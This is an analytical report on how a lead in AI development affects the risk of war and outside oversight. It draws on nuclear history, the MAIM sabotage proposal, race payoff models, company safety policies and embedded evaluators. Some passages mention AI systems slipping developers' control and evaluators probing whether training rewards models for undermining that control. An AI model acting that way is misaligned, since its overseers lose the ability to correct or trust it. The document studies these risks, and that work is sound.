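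In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options against China's nuclear program that ranged from propaganda to sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman called overt force unrealistic, though he thought Soviet cooperation would make it more effective. In July Kennedy's envoy raised the subject with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest and said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Kennedy asked the son of Taiwan's ruler whether aircraft could really carry 300 to 500 commandos to plants deep inside China. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing. It required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

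Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. He expected China to stay cautious because the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could do in return. In an April 1964 study, he estimated that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might also miss some of the plants, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

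On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation, and he agreed. The coming election and his wish to avoid a war with China probably also influenced him. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

In Powell's terms, Kennedy expected a large Δ and Robert Johnson expected a small one. Johnson was closer to the truth, since the bomb did not lead China into the aggression Kennedy had feared. An attack would also have achieved less than a war does in Powell's model, where the winner settles the dispute permanently. The United States might have had to attack again within a few years, against underground plants with better air defences.

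The planners did not know which plant mattered most. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used uranium enriched at the Lanzhou plant, which Robert Johnson thought China might never be able to finish. A raid on Baotou alone would not have stopped the test. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower, but the analysts still predicted that China would not test before 1965.

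### Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel believed Iraq would use to make a nuclear bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes the raid as a success in destroying the reactor but arguably a strategic failure. Even the United States condemned it, and later evidence suggested that it had made Iraq more determined to build a bomb.

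Much of that evidence comes from Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

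The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises one researcher's findings on Iraq's nuclear programme in the years before Israel's raid. The programme was drifting, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was poorly suited to making one. This is strong evidence that Iraq was not close to having a bomb when Israel attacked.

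It is harder to say whether the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, so Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway and used an easier route. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it produced a bomb.

International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes may temporarily halt a nuclear programme but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the attacks that states have carried out or considered and finds them relatively rare, so there are few cases to learn from.

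### The missile gap

A country can react to a lead that does not exist. After the Soviet missile test and Sputnik launches of 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the missile gap.

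An American estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had deployed very few intercontinental missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that February that there was no missile gap. But the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Fear of a Soviet lead had helped start the build-up, and domestic politics and the armed forces' own ambitions kept it going after the evidence changed.

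The Soviet Union was now plainly behind. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how large the American lead was, and a year later Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about his reasons, but one was probably to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. His bluff had brought the Soviet Union prestige for a few years, then left it further behind and in a more dangerous position.

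Neither country attacked the other, as Powell's condition would predict when each could do the other enormous damage. They responded by building more missiles and moving them closer. An exaggerated belief in a Chinese or American lead in AI could also make both countries develop it faster without starting a war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals will not simply let one state pull far ahead in AI. Hendrycks runs a safety research centre, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of a company that supplies training data. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works as follows:

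1. A state sees that a rival's project may soon produce superintelligence.
2. It expects to be in danger whether the rival loses control of the AI or keeps it.
3. It threatens to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.
4. The rival expects the project to fail and does not attempt it, and the same threat restrains the first state.

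This kind of deterrence avoids the commitment problem because the follower relies on its own ability to prevent the shift in power rather than on the leader's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it would also slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its work. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side needs enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to disrupt it. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. The German case is the closest to a follower attacking a leader, because the Allies feared that Germany was ahead.

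A state may not learn of a rival's progress in time to sabotage it. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but not the models inside it. Suppose a state needs four months to learn of a rival's new internal model and two more to prepare an attack. It will be too late if the rival can go from that model to an overwhelming advantage in five months. States would have the strongest reason to use sabotage during an intelligence explosion, when they would also have the least time to do it.

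A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs a red line that would trigger an attack. This line is hard to set because AI improves incrementally and the same research produces commercial products. Sabotaging every large training run would mean attacking ordinary business, while waiting for proof of superintelligence may mean acting too late. The two sides would also have to agree roughly on where the line is, or one might cross it by accident.

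A successful cyberattack on a rival's training run might gain only weeks, because the company can restart the run from a backup. An attack could also persuade a government to put more money into a better hidden project, as Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may improve monitoring so much that covert sabotage stops working. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

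Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could escalate because it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. The ability to cripple the other side's AI might also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. In Powell's model, if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by f, then 2f replaces Δ, the shift in power, in the condition for war, so an f of 0.15 is as dangerous as a 30-percentage-point shift in power.

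Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, they did not think they had to attack regardless of how diplomacy turned out. He finds it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle. For example, a crisis over Taiwan might become harder to contain if each side expected the other to attack its data centres.

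These objections apply to some projects more than others. Sabotage threatens a slow project at one huge site far more than a fast one spread over many data centres. If states took the threat seriously, they would have a reason to hide and disperse their projects, which would weaken the threat.

### How the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate a race to superintelligence, also make that race extremely dangerous.

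The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive to attack first. The rival might hold back if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no reason to race it. It might also hold back if it did not know about the project, but something so large would be very difficult to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win the race, which requires a contest so close that the leader has no safety margin.

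The leader might also lose control of its AI, and an AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their fellow citizens. An American project meant to save democracy from China could end it at home, especially if the project was secret and hurried.

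The argument is strong against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage, but much weaker against those who want a lead for economic reasons or a moderate military edge. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue general technological superiority without racing to superintelligence.

The danger of war is the least certain part. To attack, the rival would have to believe that it could stop the project with a limited strike and that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war, but the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

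### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence put states in a trust dilemma.

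In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think imperfect verification would be enough.

That result depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, the payoff stays at 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a race, while the other two payoffs change.

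| Racing alone is worth | Holding back alone is worth | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 9 | −20 | 95% |
| 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

In the last row, winning alone is better than joint restraint, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the real situation resembles that row depends on how likely a government thinks a safe win is and how much it values winning. Someone who expects careful developers to keep the risk very small could reasonably see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects war or loss of control would see a trust dilemma. If the American and Chinese governments disagree about this, the more confident one will want to race, and the other will have to assume that it will race.

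Fearon considers it "farfetched" that two states would fail to cooperate in a trust dilemma if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. If the United States and China were both in such a dilemma and knew it, they should be able to agree fairly easily. They are still competing, which suggests that at least one government does not see the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do, or does not believe that it could detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman would probably give the first explanation, because they see political will as a greater obstacle than verification.

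An agreement would also have to deal with the commitment problem. Chadefaux (2011) shows in *Bargaining over power* that, in a model where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. A rising state can, for example, give up an armament programme before it becomes a threat. In AI, the leader could limit its own project while the follower can still respond, which would be more believable than promising to behave well after winning. The leader would also have to convince the follower that it was not continuing in secret.

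## How a lead affects outside oversight

A lead can make outside oversight easier or harder. A leader that hides its best work from rivals tends to hide it from the public and much of its own government too, which makes oversight harder.

A long lead gives outside evaluators time to test new AI models. Suppose testing takes three months. A company seven months ahead of its nearest rival could wait for the results and keep its lead, but a company one month ahead could not. A long lead also means there are fewer developers to oversee. If only American companies can build the most capable models, American law can cover all of them and exempt smaller developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the legislation Amodei proposed in November would apply only to frontier companies.

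A long lead means that most people who understand the newest systems work for the leader. Regulators have to get their information from the leader, but it has a reason to tell them little, because anything it discloses may help followers catch up.

The leader also has more influence over what counts as responsible behaviour. Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he thinks they copy a leading company most readily. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

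### Congress and the atomic bomb

Most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for, because the War Department hid it in broad Army budget lines. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. The plant was being built to make plutonium. Truman received a full briefing on the bomb only on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

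The war with Germany was a good reason to keep the Manhattan Project secret, but the secrecy hid the project from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had already read thousands of pages from their spies by the time most American legislators learned that the project existed.

After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy and would have punished breaches of secrecy severely. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It moved the programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Commission had to keep a joint committee of 18 senators and representatives "fully and currently informed". The Act also created the General Advisory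 Committee.

The same law defined almost all information about making atomic weapons as "restricted data", which stayed secret indefinitely unless the Commission decided to release it. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Even Truman does not seem to have known exactly how few bombs the country had until the new commissioners told him in April 1947.

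Congress established civilian control of atomic energy through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, while the United States had a monopoly that many officials expected to last for years. The American lead only partly explains the Act's timing, because the end of the war also helped make it possible. Oversight had less influence once the lead looked short. About five months after the first Soviet test, Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee and most of the commissioners.

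### Company rules that depend on competitors

Private companies own the leading AI systems and set many of their own rules for developing them. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in 2023. That version, as quoted by PC Gamer, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

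The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July makes the company's commitments to delay depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

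| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
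| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that it has contained the risk | None to delay |

In the first situation, the commitment to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy does not specify how many months would be significant, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. The company also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the commitments do not cover. It postponed its next model in November, but Amodei describes this as an experiment, according to Diario TI.

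Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could require a pause.

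Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making people think the promise was binding. A LessWrong commenter replies that the old text was clearly unconditional, so making it conditional is a "massive" change.

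The new policy has its own incentive problem, because Anthropic can free itself from the commitment to delay by deciding that its lead is too small. The commitment may also rarely apply, because American companies are usually only a few months apart and keep their strongest models in-house for part of that time. Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no rival was close. The commitment is therefore weakest when a careless rival is close, which is also when the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger.

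OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was last updated in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it announced the update, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
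- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for such a clause is that once a rival has released a dangerous system, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less of the total harm. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the clause does not depend on who is ahead, so OpenAI could have a year's lead and still relax its rules because a rival had released a dangerous system.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". The clause requires OpenAI to keep its standards above the rival's, which limits how far they can fall. But if several companies had the same clause, the least careful one could cause all the others to lower their standards towards its own, unless they took the condition about overall risk seriously. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met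 the conditions.

The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the highest danger level for hacking.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see how the company trained it or used it beforehand. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

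Such evaluators could establish when a company first used a model internally, which would correct one of the main biases in measuring leads. They could also check whether a company had paused training or observed a waiting period. If rival companies trusted the evaluators, each would have less reason to fear that the others were secretly speeding up.

Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The programmes differ most in how freely evaluators can look around.

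| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information relevant to agreed questions, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Mainly with employees OpenAI has approved |
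| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |

METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

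Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining their developers' control. It will also examine whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see some unreleased models, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

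Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they reveal what evaluators have missed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also sees a retreat from Altman's pledge, though he approves of the organisations OpenAI chose. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

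OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to give evaluators deeper access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

Even METR's wider access has not let the public see much. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This speed-up largely determines whether a lead in AI can grow on its own. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it included "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions.

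Anthropic's reason is plausible, because followers do learn from leaders. But it means that the more useful a company's discoveries are to its rivals, the less the public can check the company's claims about those discoveries. Anthropic has also become more secretive internally. Since July it has promised to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

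In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who runs another security firm, welcomed the programme and hoped other companies would copy it. Six people can still check a specific claim, such as the date when training stopped, but they are much less able to establish that nothing has gone wrong anywhere in the company.

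Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator with no financial stake in a company may still hesitate to criticise it if the evaluator depends on future access. The comparison with banks fails here because a bank does not choose its supervisor.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit (2026) reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding".

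The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall short of the access Altman promised, which suggests that the accord requires less than that.

Amodei's November proposals would require companies to let government agencies or licensed testers examine their frontier models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. He argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

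### How large a lead would be enough

People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, that the United States should first get further ahead of China so that it would feel more comfortable about slowing down. She doubts that it ever would. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough, and American policy seems to assume that a larger lead is always better, a standard that no lead can meet.

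She thinks the obstacle is mainly a fear of losing to China, and argues that the Chinese strengths people point to would matter little during a slowdown:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips rather than power.
- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
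- **Data.** Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a "permanent cudgel" against regulating the speed of AI development. She makes a good case that fears of falling behind are exaggerated, but it is harder to show that no lead would ever be enough. The Atomic Energy Act is a partial counterexample, although it changed who controlled the technology rather than trying to slow it down. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Supporters of a larger lead could answer Qian by specifying in advance how large it must be, such as 12 months on a particular index, and which rules they would accept once the United States reached it.

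The main reply to Qian is that a country loses much of its influence over the rules when it loses its lead. American courts and regulators could do little about a more capable AI system in China, whose government faces no competitive elections or independent courts. Amodei makes a version of this argument against stopping AI development.

The reply is strong against rules that would use up the whole lead, but many rules would cost much less. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. If a fifth of all its research compute went to monitoring, the Institute for Progress's estimate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute would put the cost at

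3.25 × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 1.05 months.

A lead of about seven months could absorb that. Evaluators would use even less compute, though each additional person with access makes a leak slightly more likely.

The reply also assumes that the leading country holds its own developers to account. The United States was a democracy in 1945, but only a small group of officials helped decide how to use the atomic bomb, and most of Congress did not know it existed.
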